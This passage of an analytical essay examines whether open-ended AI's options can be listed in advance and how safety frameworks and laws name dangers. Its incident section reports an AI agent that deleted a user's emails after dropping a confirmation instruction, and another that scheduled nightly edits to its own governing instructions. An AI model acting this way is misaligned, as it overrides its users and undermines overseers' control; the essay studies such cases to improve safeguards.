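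In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2017) apply this limit to cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, with a rule that sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its neighbors. An isolated row of $w$ cells repeats within $2^w$ steps, whatever the rule.

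A closed machine whose artifacts depend only on its state therefore has a finite list of possible artifacts, but nobody will ever reach the end of it. A machine with 300 bits, enough to store about 37 characters of text, has roughly $2\times10^{90}$ states. Going through them all at a billion billion states per second would take more than $10^{64}$ years.

A machine that receives outside input can exceed the limit. In a toy example from Adams and colleagues, a system with six states must repeat within six steps in isolation, but it goes 13 steps before repeating when another system keeps switching it between two rules. They count a system as open-ended only if it runs longer without repeating than its isolated versions can, and also follows a path that no isolated version with a fixed rule could follow. They tried three ways of varying the rule. The most successful made the rule depend partly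 on the system's own state, and it was the only one that kept producing open-ended systems as the systems grew.

An AI agent with access to the internet or a laboratory is open in this sense. To generate its artifacts, we would need every input it will receive from the world as well as its program. The agent and its surroundings together might still form a closed, finite system that would eventually repeat, but too far in the future to matter. López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks*, take a similar view of life on Earth, which they call "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales even though it is finite. In their simulations of networks of 100 on-off switches, ordinary deterministic networks scored zero for sustained novelty because each settled into a single repeating loop.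 Some networks whose rules could change at random scored higher.

### Programs that no procedure can sort

Computability theory seems to pose a more serious obstacle. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is far more general. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

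For example, suppose a checker could determine whether any given program will ever print the word "fire". To find out whether a program $P$ stops, somebody could write a new program that runs $P$ silently and prints "fire" exactly when $P$ finishes. Using the checker on the new program would then show whether $P$ stops. Turing proved that nothing can do this for every $P$, so the checker cannot exist.

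This matters for any AI that can write and run programs. A computer can list all possible programs in order of length, but no procedure can correctly determine, for every program on the list, whether it will print "fire".

However, the theorem concerns every program, and particular programs are often easy to check. A program that prints "hello" and stops will not print "fire". A checker can also avoid wrong answers if it can answer "don't know" when necessary. And engineers can write a program for which they can prove how it will behave, or filter its output to delete the word "fire".

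The theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory. To find out whether a program prints "fire" within a million steps, we can run it for a million steps. If the program is closed and has $n$ bits of memory, running it for $2^n$ steps is enough to tell whether it will ever print "fire", because if it is still running by then, it is repeating itself. That may take absurdly long, but Rice's theorem isn't about running time. Likewise, a language model's reply of at most 1,000 tokens is a finite calculation, and we can find out what it will be by running the model. It is harder to predict how the reply would affect the person reading it, but that isn't a question about programs.

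Rice's theorem also has no particular connection with open-endedness. It applied equally to the programs of 1953, which were not open-ended.

### Unpredictable adaptation

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, do try to prove a connection. They model an organism or a population as a program that passes through a series of states $M_1, M_2, \ldots$ in an environment $E$ that may also change. The system is adapted at time $t$ if a short program could work out the environment from the system's state:

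$$K(E(t)\mid M_t)\le\epsilon.$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $E(t)$ when given $M_t$. In the paper's example, an organism has to find food on a grid. The organism is adapted if a short set of rules for interpreting its DNA gives the food's coordinates.

They call a system open-ended if it always eventually reaches a more complex state. They point out that this definition is too easy to meet, because on some measures of complexity, a program that prints every possible string in order would qualify. They therefore define *strong* open-ended evolution, which also requires that complexity never fall back very far. They use three measures of complexity that treat random strings as simple, because a random string has no structure to describe.

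Their main theorem is that if a system keeps adapting and is strongly open-ended on these measures, no program can calculate the times at which it is adapted, even with a complete description of the system, its environment and its starting point. An algorithm can find only a limited number of these times.

The argument is roughly that if a program could calculate the $i$th adaptation time from $i$, anyone could describe the $i$th adapted state by giving that program, the system's rules and $i$. The program and rules have a fixed length, so only $i$ gets longer, and most large numbers look random, with no structure of their own. Infinitely many adapted states would therefore have hardly any more structure than the early ones, so complexity wouldn't keep growing.

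The theorem applies to deterministic, computable systems with infinitely many possible states, and no physical computer has infinitely many. It also concerns when the system will be adapted, not which states it will pass through. Running the system still generates these states in order, and the proof does not rule out finding what a particular system does in its first million steps.

A worse problem is that ordinary programs may never meet the theorem's conditions. The paper's one example, based on work by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, is a system that nobody could run without first solving Turing's halting problem. If an ordinary program did qualify, we could run it alongside its environment and, at each step, try all the short programs that might connect the two, giving each more time on every round. We would eventually find every adaptation, and so infinitely many adaptation times.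 But Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this for a strongly open-ended system. If this reasoning is right, no ordinary program in a computable environment can be strongly open-ended in their sense. The theorem would then limit what an AI could become, and we would learn little from it about how well people could foresee what the AI does.

### Tomorrow's knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued more simply in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, because anyone who knew today exactly what people will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. He extended this to machines, arguing that a calculating machine that tried to predict its own future results would get the answer only after the event. The physicist David Deutsch developed a similar view in *The Beginning of Infinity*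 (2011). Hughes and colleagues cite Deutsch when they write of the "inherent unpredictability of knowledge creation", and infer that some safety problems with open-ended AI may be unavoidable, though people could solve them as they arise.

Popper's argument is hard to fault because it is close to a truism, but it applies only to people who lack the knowledge in question. A chemistry teacher can predict what the pupils will discover in tomorrow's practical. People would presumably know less than a superhuman AI, so they could not predict its discoveries in this way, though another AI might be able to.

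The argument also concerns the full content of a discovery, but people often know something useful in advance without knowing all of it. By the end of the 1960s, for example, mathematicians knew that the exponent of matrix multiplication lay between 2 and about 2.81, but not its exact value. The possible outcomes for a conjecture are even easier to list. Nobody can predict what a cancer laboratory will find next year, but the finding will almost certainly be about cancer.

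Unpredictability doesn't prevent listing either, since any discovery that fits into 1,000 tokens is already on the list of possible replies. Popper's argument does rule out picking out the right entries before anyone has made the discoveries.

### The uses of a screwdriver

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and several colleagues think that even the possibilities cannot be listed. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) contrast biology with physics in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*. A physicist studying balls on a billiard table can define every possible combination of positions and speeds before the first shot. They argue that nobody can do this for evolution, because the features that matter keep changing.

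Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder, an air-filled sac that lets a fish stay at a given depth. They trace it to the lungs of lungfish. Water got into some lungs, leaving a sac of air and water that helped control buoyancy. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live in one. Longo and colleagues think no one could name all the new functions that parts of the human body might acquire in the next three million years, because we can't name all the environments our descendants might live in and couldn't tell when the list was complete. They conclude that we "do not even know what 'can' happen".

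Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, apply the same idea to tools. A screwdriver can turn screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door, or spear a fish if somebody ties it to a stick. They reject any particular number of uses and doubt that anyone could show the number to be infinite, so they call it "indefinite". Nobody in 1265 could have used a screwdriver to short-circuit an electrical connection, and new uses will presumably turn up over the next thousand years. They add that the uses have no natural order and that nobody can deduce one from another. From this they conclude that set theory, numbers and equations cannot describe emerging uses.

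That conclusion is too strong. People describe uses of a screwdriver in words, and a computer can list every string of words in order of length. Such a list would have included "short-circuit a connection" even in 1265. The uses may have no natural order, but the list doesn't need one, because strings of the same length can be sorted alphabetically.

Kauffman and Roli answer this with Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. They follow the biologist Maël Montévil in arguing that only a reader's experience and history make one of those books different from a random string of letters. In 1265 no reader could have made sense of "short-circuit", so the list would have been useless at the time. This is an argument against a list that people can understand, or that tells them what each entry would do, but it doesn't show that no rule generates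 the entries.

Kauffman and Roli's example of proteins shows the difference between listing things and listing their possible uses. A protein of 200 amino acids has one of 20 at each position, which gives $20^{200}$, or about $10^{260}$, possibilities. The universe will never make more than a tiny fraction of them. (Kauffman and Roli write that making them all would take $10^{37}$ times the age of the universe, even if every particle produced one at every smallest possible moment. Their own figures give $10^{120}$, which strengthens their case.) Even so, a one-sentence rule is enough to list all these proteins, though nobody can add to the list what each one might do in some future organism.

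Some options become available only after others have been taken. For example, a worm can live in a swim bladder only once swim bladders have evolved. A complete list of options may therefore become incomplete later.

### Can an algorithm find a new use?

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that general AI is impossible as long as AI consists of algorithms. In their view, a general intelligence must be able to improvise, for example by plugging a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some duct tape. This requires noticing new uses for things, and nobody can list those uses in advance. They argue that an algorithm can work only with the objects and properties its designers have defined, or with what follows from them, so it cannot find a really new use. They infer that truly open-ended evolution inside a computer is also impossible.

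If they are right, no AI of the present kind will be open-ended. Anyone who also believed that superhuman AI must be open-ended would have to conclude that it can't be built from algorithms.

They illustrate the argument with a robot that has to open coconuts and whose only tool is an engine block it has been using as a paperweight. By moving around at random, the robot may bump into the block and find that it is hard and has sharp corners. But they argue that it would have no way to know that these properties matter and that the block's ability to slide to the left does not. Opening a coconut may also take several steps, with no sign of progress until the last one works. They conclude that the robot could succeed only by luck or because its programmers had already given it the relevant facts.

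Searching with little feedback is hard for the robot, but this is a familiar problem that animals face too. It doesn't show that an algorithm can't represent the use. The robot's designers may have defined only motor commands and camera images, but those are enough to describe hitting a coconut against a corner, even if nobody has thought of doing it. The evolutionary algorithm that turned its transistors into a radio found a use for them that nobody had listed.

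Roli and colleagues accept that a program could work out how to open the coconut with the engine block if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. But they don't count this as discovering a new use. A language model has read all three facts many times. Any adult who would think of using the block already knows them too, so it seems unfair to credit the adult with a discovery and not the model. If nothing that follows from prior knowledge counts as a discovery, very few human inventions would count.

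### The record since 2022

Developments since the paper came out count against its argument. Among AI achievements up to 2026, Genewein and colleagues mention systems that propose and compare hypotheses about new medical uses for existing drugs. According to the paper's argument, algorithms can't find new uses for known objects. Genewein and colleagues also mention AI that found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. Each flaw would let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control than they should have. Exploiting such a flaw is a use of the software that its programmers never intended and hadn't listed.

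Roli and colleagues could reply that all these flaws follow logically from the kernel's code, so finding them is only deduction. They make a similar point about chess programs, whose moves surprise people but still follow from the rules. This reply saves their argument but makes deduction a weak limit, since it would include discovering a thousand flaws that skilled programmers had overlooked.

Mathematics is even more awkward for them, because they chose it as an example of what algorithms cannot do. They describe how Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem by stumbling through dark rooms until he found each light switch, and they write that such an insight "is not algorithmic". In 2026, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which people had tried and failed to prove since the late 2000s, so algorithms can have insight unless that proof needed none.

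These results don't address the part of the argument about goals. Roli and colleagues hold that organisms want things because they have to keep themselves alive, whereas an algorithm's goals come from its designers. People did choose the problems in all these cases. Later papers put more weight on this point. *Naturalizing relevance realization* argues that no algorithm can fully capture how a living thing picks out what is relevant to it. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) argues that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and most problems are poorly defined, while an algorithm has access to everything in its own small world. That description of algorithms is fair for a chess program but poor for an AI agent searching the web, which reads a few pages at a time, some of them wrong.

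Roli and colleagues also argue that nothing an AI does comes from its own history. A commenter in an online discussion, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, replies that a language model's weights and context are a stored history. The reply seems right about memory, but it doesn't address the point about wanting things.

Their argument can't rule out both a complete list of an AI's options and open-ended AI. If algorithms can't go beyond what their designers defined, then everything an AI could do lies within a space that people have already specified, and a rule can generate it. If algorithms can find new uses for things, then those uses are hard to foresee for AI as well, but the argument against open-ended AI no longer holds.

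### Forecasts that improve with time

Novelty makes the system's options hard to list, but the 2024 definition also requires learnability, which makes them easier to forecast. If people keep revising a list of what the system is likely to do, each revision should be more accurate than the last about any given future date.

In the coin-flip walk, a list with about a 95% chance of including the counter's position 100 flips from now must cover about 20 places on either side of its current position. For 25 flips ahead, about 10 places on either side are enough. A list revised every 25 flips can therefore be half as long, no matter how many flips have passed or how far the counter has moved.

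But learnability promises less than it may seem to. It guarantees better forecasts of a fixed date as that date approaches, and it doesn't guarantee better forecasts of what comes next. Suppose the steps of the walk grow, so that step number $s$ covers a distance of $\sqrt{2s-1}$ in a direction that the coin decides. The expected loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]=T^2-t^2.$$

This expected loss still rises with $T$ and falls with $t$, so the walk has both novelty and learnability. Between step 100 and step 150, the expected loss for step 200 drops from 30,000 to 17,500, but the expected loss for the next step rises from 201 to 301. As the walk continues, each next step becomes harder to predict, even though predictions of any fixed later step improve. With a system like that, people would have to revise their list more and more often to keep it as accurate as before.

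The definition doesn't determine which pattern a real AI would follow, because that depends on the AI. The growing walk is the better model if each discovery makes the next one larger. If the easy discoveries come first and later ones are small refinements, the steps shrink and the forecasts improve in every respect.

No amount of observation guarantees a complete list of an open-ended system's options. An observer learns only from what the system has done, and such a system can overlook a simple option for years, as Go programs did. A list based on its history would omit that option until the system tried it.

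### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. Betting on a roulette wheel is a risk, while starting a business that nobody has tried before is closer to what is now called Knightian uncertainty. Hughes and colleagues suggest, "somewhat imprecisely" as they put it, that an open-ended system is one that causes Knightian uncertainty in an observer who is learning. Their argument draws on another economist, George Shackle, who proposed measuring surprise by how astonished we would be if something happened while we still saw the world as we do now. For an observer of an open-ended system, that kind of surprise keeps growing.

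The comparison with Knightian uncertainty is suggestive but imprecise. The coin-flip walk is open-ended under their definition, but it involves only risk, because anyone can calculate the exact odds of every position. An urn with an unknown mixture of red and black balls is a standard example of Knightian uncertainty, but a single draw from it is not open-ended. The possible outcomes of that draw, red and black, can also be listed completely even though the odds are unknown.

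Learnability also fits rather badly with Knightian uncertainty. An observer whose expected losses fall steadily has some quantifiable knowledge, which Knightian uncertainty is supposed to exclude.

Kauffman and Roli consider the more extreme situation, where people don't know the possible outcomes. They argue that without a full set of outcomes nobody can define probabilities, and so nobody can even estimate how wrong a forecast might be. If they are right, a list that ends with "anything else" would be much less useful, because nobody could tell whether to give that last entry a 1% chance or a 60% chance.

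But statisticians have been estimating the chance of the unforeseen since the 1950s, using a method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Turing's. It requires only a count of how many kinds of thing have turned up exactly once. Suppose evaluators have sorted the last 200 things a system did into kinds, and 10 of those kinds have a single example. The estimated chance that the next thing will be of an entirely new kind is

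$$\frac{10}{200}=5\%.$$

The method doesn't require anyone to guess what the new kind would be, but it assumes that the system will keep behaving as it has so far. An open-ended system may not, so the 5% could soon be out of date. Evaluators could recalculate it after every batch of results, and a rising figure would be a sign that their list was covering less of what the system does.

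## What follows for safety rules that name dangers in advance?

Safety rules that name dangers in advance still work for dangers that people understand well enough to test for. But no developer can expect to list everything an open-ended system might do, so the rules also need protections that work even when nobody has foreseen the danger. The most promising is to limit what a system can act on, although this makes the system less useful.

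### What open-endedness researchers conclude

In 2019 Clune worried that an AI-generating algorithm might succeed without warning. Researchers could add one last ingredient to a system that had done little of interest and set off a runaway process that produced an intelligence superior to their own. Clune thought this was unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of progress first, but he considered it possible that the first researchers to succeed would realize it only afterward. He also thought the resulting AI would be less likely to share human values than one people had built piece by piece. For example, if researchers copied evolution's ruthless competition, they might get an AI that was violent and deceptive because those traits had helped it win. He published the idea anyway, partly because he expected somebody to take this path if it was the fastest, and he wanted people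 to know the risks.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, attribute much of the difficulty of controlling open-ended systems to indirectness. A developer can train an accurate image classifier by rewarding accuracy, but one who wants an open-ended search to produce intelligence has to reward something else, such as survival, and hope that intelligence follows. The resulting agents may also have goals that differ from what was rewarded. For example, evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet many people use birth control.

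Many AI safety researchers would treat this mismatch as a fault. Ecoffet and colleagues think it is sometimes welcome, since people arguably created much of what they value by pursuing goals beyond reproduction. This is a fair point about people, but it gives little reason to expect that an AI that went beyond its original incentives would move toward our values, unless, as Ecoffet and colleagues note, there are moral truths that any rational agent would recognize.

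They offer few confident recommendations, but they propose experiments. In one, researchers would pause an open-ended search, copy it, and continue each copy with different random choices. If the copies kept inventing much the same things, people could forecast what a system would produce by watching other runs of it, but those runs would be a poor guide if the copies soon diverged. Another experiment would test whether a search can find good solutions of some kinds without ever finding good solutions of undesirable kinds. The researchers would give the search lists of both kinds at the start, so success would show only that it can avoid dangers somebody has already named.

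Hughes and colleagues are more optimistic that people can solve unforeseen problems as they arise. They want safety to be "anti-fragile", the writer Nassim Taleb's word for things that get stronger when something goes wrong. They also want open-ended systems to alert people to unexpected and possibly important artifacts. They recognize that rules are hard to time, because rule-makers who act early have little information, while those who wait may find an undesirable technology already entrenched.

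Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, want researchers to address the risks beforehand. (The paper's original title was *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*.) They argue that no single safety test is enough, because artifacts that people judge safe today may say little about later ones. They write $R_t(X)$ for the harm that an observer at time $t$ expects from artifact $X$, and $\epsilon$ for the most harm that is acceptable. A safety certificate fails if there is an artifact $X_{t'}$ and a later one $X_T$ for which

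$$R_t(X_{t'})\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad R_t(X_T)>\epsilon.$$

However, both estimates belong to the same observer at the same time, so this observer can already see that the later artifact is too risky. The more worrying case is one where the later artifact also looks safe at time $t$, and people find out otherwise when it appears:

$$R_t(X_T)\le\epsilon<R_T(X_T).$$

An open-ended system's later artifacts become dangerous only if the system can produce or do something harmful. The coin-flip walk, for example, is open-ended but will never hurt anyone.

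The main disagreement is therefore about timing. Solving problems as they arise works if the early ones are small enough to recover from, but a sudden success of the kind Clune describes might leave no time for that. It also matters whether people can examine an artifact before it has any effect. A flawed proof can go unused until somebody finds the mistake, but an agent that acts immediately may do damage before anyone examines it. Sheth and colleagues don't want to restrict open-ended research broadly, and Hughes and colleagues want safety research to proceed alongside it, so their positions are closer in practice than "precede" and "as they arise" suggest.

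### How current rules list dangers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. An AI system crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds. The third concerns systems that have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly commit sabotage, making a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth concerns systems that can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams.

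Automated research differs from the other entries because it isn't harmful in itself. Anthropic includes it partly because faster AI research could bring on "all of the threats listed above (and more)" very quickly. It will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The threshold could give some warning of dangers that nobody has named, since it depends on how fast capabilities are growing rather than on what they are.

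Anthropic also specifies less in advance than it used to. The first version of the policy set protections for each level, but Anthropic now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, because it can't yet say in detail which tests or protections will be needed. It has to publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining how it chose which dangers to assess. The argument about misaligned AI in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes the claim that "threat modeling is sufficient". Yet the company lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which is close to Clune's worry.

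OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three "Tracked Categories", including biological and chemical capabilities. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger has to meet five criteria to qualify, one of which is that people can measure it. Requiring measurability makes sense, because a threshold that nobody can measure will never trigger a response. But a danger that nobody foresaw will probably fail this criterion at first, since nobody will have built a way to measure it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a second list for dangers that don't yet qualify, such as AI that works independently for long periods or undermines safeguards. The original *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* went further and included a continuing search for unknown kinds of risk.

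The other document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), covers cyber offense, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI wrote it to show how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU. A year earlier, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies. So a list can lose an entry and later regain a similar one, in this case probably because regulators wanted it there.

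California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines catastrophic risk by both outcome and means. It covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An analysis for the California State Assembly adds that the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, these are giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention, and evading the control of a developer or user. The law requires both the harm and one of these acts, although the Forum presents them as alternatives. If a model gave bad advice about drug doses and 200 people died, this would not qualify,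 because bad advice isn't on the list.

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code names the same four areas as OpenAI's governance framework and also requires signatories to look for other large-scale risks. Under its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), one developer assesses the four areas for each model, then looks for any additional risk that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. This search would cover the bad advice about drug doses only if someone thought of that risk.

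| Rules | Means named | Outcomes named | Search for unnamed dangers | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Weapons help, sabotage, automated research | Catastrophe, with no general numerical threshold | Company must explain how it chose its list | Nine versions since September 2023 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Three tracked areas and a list of candidates | Severe harm | Explicit in the first version | Second version in April 2025 |
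| OpenAI's governance framework | Four areas | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Includes a step for identifying risks | As models, tests and laws change |
| SB 53 | Weapons help, unsupervised crime or cyberattacks, evading control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | None in the definition | Large developers update their frameworks yearly |
| EU Code | Four areas | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | Required | Developers review their frameworks at least yearly |

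The figures for OpenAI's governance framework come from Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, and the information on yearly updates under SB 53 comes from a summary by the law firm ZwillGen (2025).

The most important word in these definitions for open-ended AI is "foreseeable", because a developer who left out a danger nobody could have foreseen has arguably followed the rules.

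### A deleted inbox and an edited file

Two incidents from 2026 show how well such lists work in practice. Both involved OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can connect to their own accounts. In the first, as Sheth and colleagues describe it, a user had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting on an email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, its software condensed the session record and dropped that instruction. The agent continued its task and began deleting emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely.

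The lists included this kind of event, at least loosely. OpenAI and the EU name loss of control, and SB 53 names evading a user's control, though "evading" is a strong word for losing an instruction. None of the rules described this specific event, and it was far too small to count as a catastrophe under any of them. The rules are also written for companies that develop powerful models, and someone else may build the agent around a model.

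Sheth and colleagues use the incident to illustrate how unpredictable such agents are, but it is weak evidence about open-endedness because the agent did nothing new. Deleting an email is an ordinary command that anyone could have listed among the agent's options. An engineer who knew that the software condensed its records could also have guessed that an instruction might go missing, which is an ordinary software fault.

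In the other incident, an agent scheduled a nightly task that added instructions to the file that governed its behavior. People noticed the change only two weeks later. The nearest named danger is undermining safeguards, which OpenAI lists as a subject for research, not as a tracked category. This incident is closer to open-endedness, since the agent was changing what it would do next. A safety test on the first day would have covered an agent with different instructions from the one running two weeks later.

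Lists work better for dangers that people know how to measure. In August 2026, OpenAI tested an upcoming model called Astra and found significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. Within days, as OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains, the company concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had named the general capability in advance and had tests for it, so it could announce the problem before releasing the model, without having to predict which attacks the model might invent.

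### Covering dangers that nobody has named

Lawmakers could list only outcomes, not the means of causing them. A rule about any incident that kills more than 50 people would cover the bad drug advice and every other route to the same harm. However, developers would be less sure what to do. Evaluators can test whether a model helps people make a known poison, but they can't work out what to test from the phrase "might kill more than 50 people". Without a list of means, they may not learn that a model belongs in the category until after people have died.

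Lowering the reporting threshold would partly answer this objection. Suppose incidents that cost ten times as much are one tenth as common. Then for every incident that costs more than $1 billion, about a thousand would cost more than $1 million. Regulators who collected reports of the smaller ones would probably get many warnings before the first disaster. The deleted inbox was one such warning, though it cost far less. But some dangers have no small version, and an engineered pandemic or a runaway process that starts overnight might give no warning at all. Naming outcomes is therefore a good way to fill gaps in a list of means, but it would be a poor substitute for the list.

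Frequent revision would help with dangers that become visible gradually. If a new kind of danger appears at a random time, a yearly review will miss it for six months on average, and a review every three months will miss it for about six weeks. Anthropic also commits to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Even a 30-day deadline would have been too slow for the agent that edited its own file. If each of a system's discoveries is larger than the last, reviews would have to become increasingly frequent.

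Revision has another drawback, because a company that can easily add a danger to its list can also easily remove one. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy in the 20 months to May 2025, then five between late February and early July 2026. Some of those changes may well have been improvements, but outsiders can't easily hold a company to rules that change every month or so. One remedy would be to let companies add dangers immediately but require outside review before they remove any.

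Restricting what a system can act on requires much less foresight than listing dangers. If the email service had required confirmation for every deletion, the agent's lost instruction wouldn't have mattered. If the agent had lacked permission to edit the file that governed its behavior, it could not have changed those instructions, whatever its reason for trying. In both cases, a few limits on permissions would have been more effective than a long list of dangers. Developers can still overlook a channel through which a system can act, though, and some channels are hard to restrict because the system needs them to be useful, as an AI scientist needs to report its results.

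Sheth and colleagues also suggest limiting the search, for example by keeping new artifacts within a small distance $\epsilon$ of ones already known to be safe. If people check each new artifact and then use it as the next starting point, the system can be up to $n\epsilon$ from where it began after $n$ checks. It can still go a long way, but only as fast as people can check. If they manage 20 artifacts a week, a system that could produce 2,000 has to leave 99% of its capacity unused. A small step can also be unsafe. Removing the word "not" from an instruction hardly changes the text but reverses its meaning.

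The most cautious response is to hold a model back. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models the day the essay came out so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

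Stopping makes people wait for whatever good the models would do, and a developer who stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. The current version commits it to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead over its competitors, and only for as long as it believes the lead is significant. Anthropic argues that otherwise the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The worry is reasonable, but every developer can say the same about the others, so it is a better argument for a law that binds them all than for continuing development.

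A pause on release also leaves out systems a company uses internally. Anthropic expects sabotage by misaligned AI to be a danger first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained and tested. And developers have to decide how much they need to understand before they resume. They could reasonably wait until they know which accounts, files and machines the system can change, and have shown that they can stop the system. If they waited to understand everything an open-ended system will produce, they would never resume, because there would always be something new.
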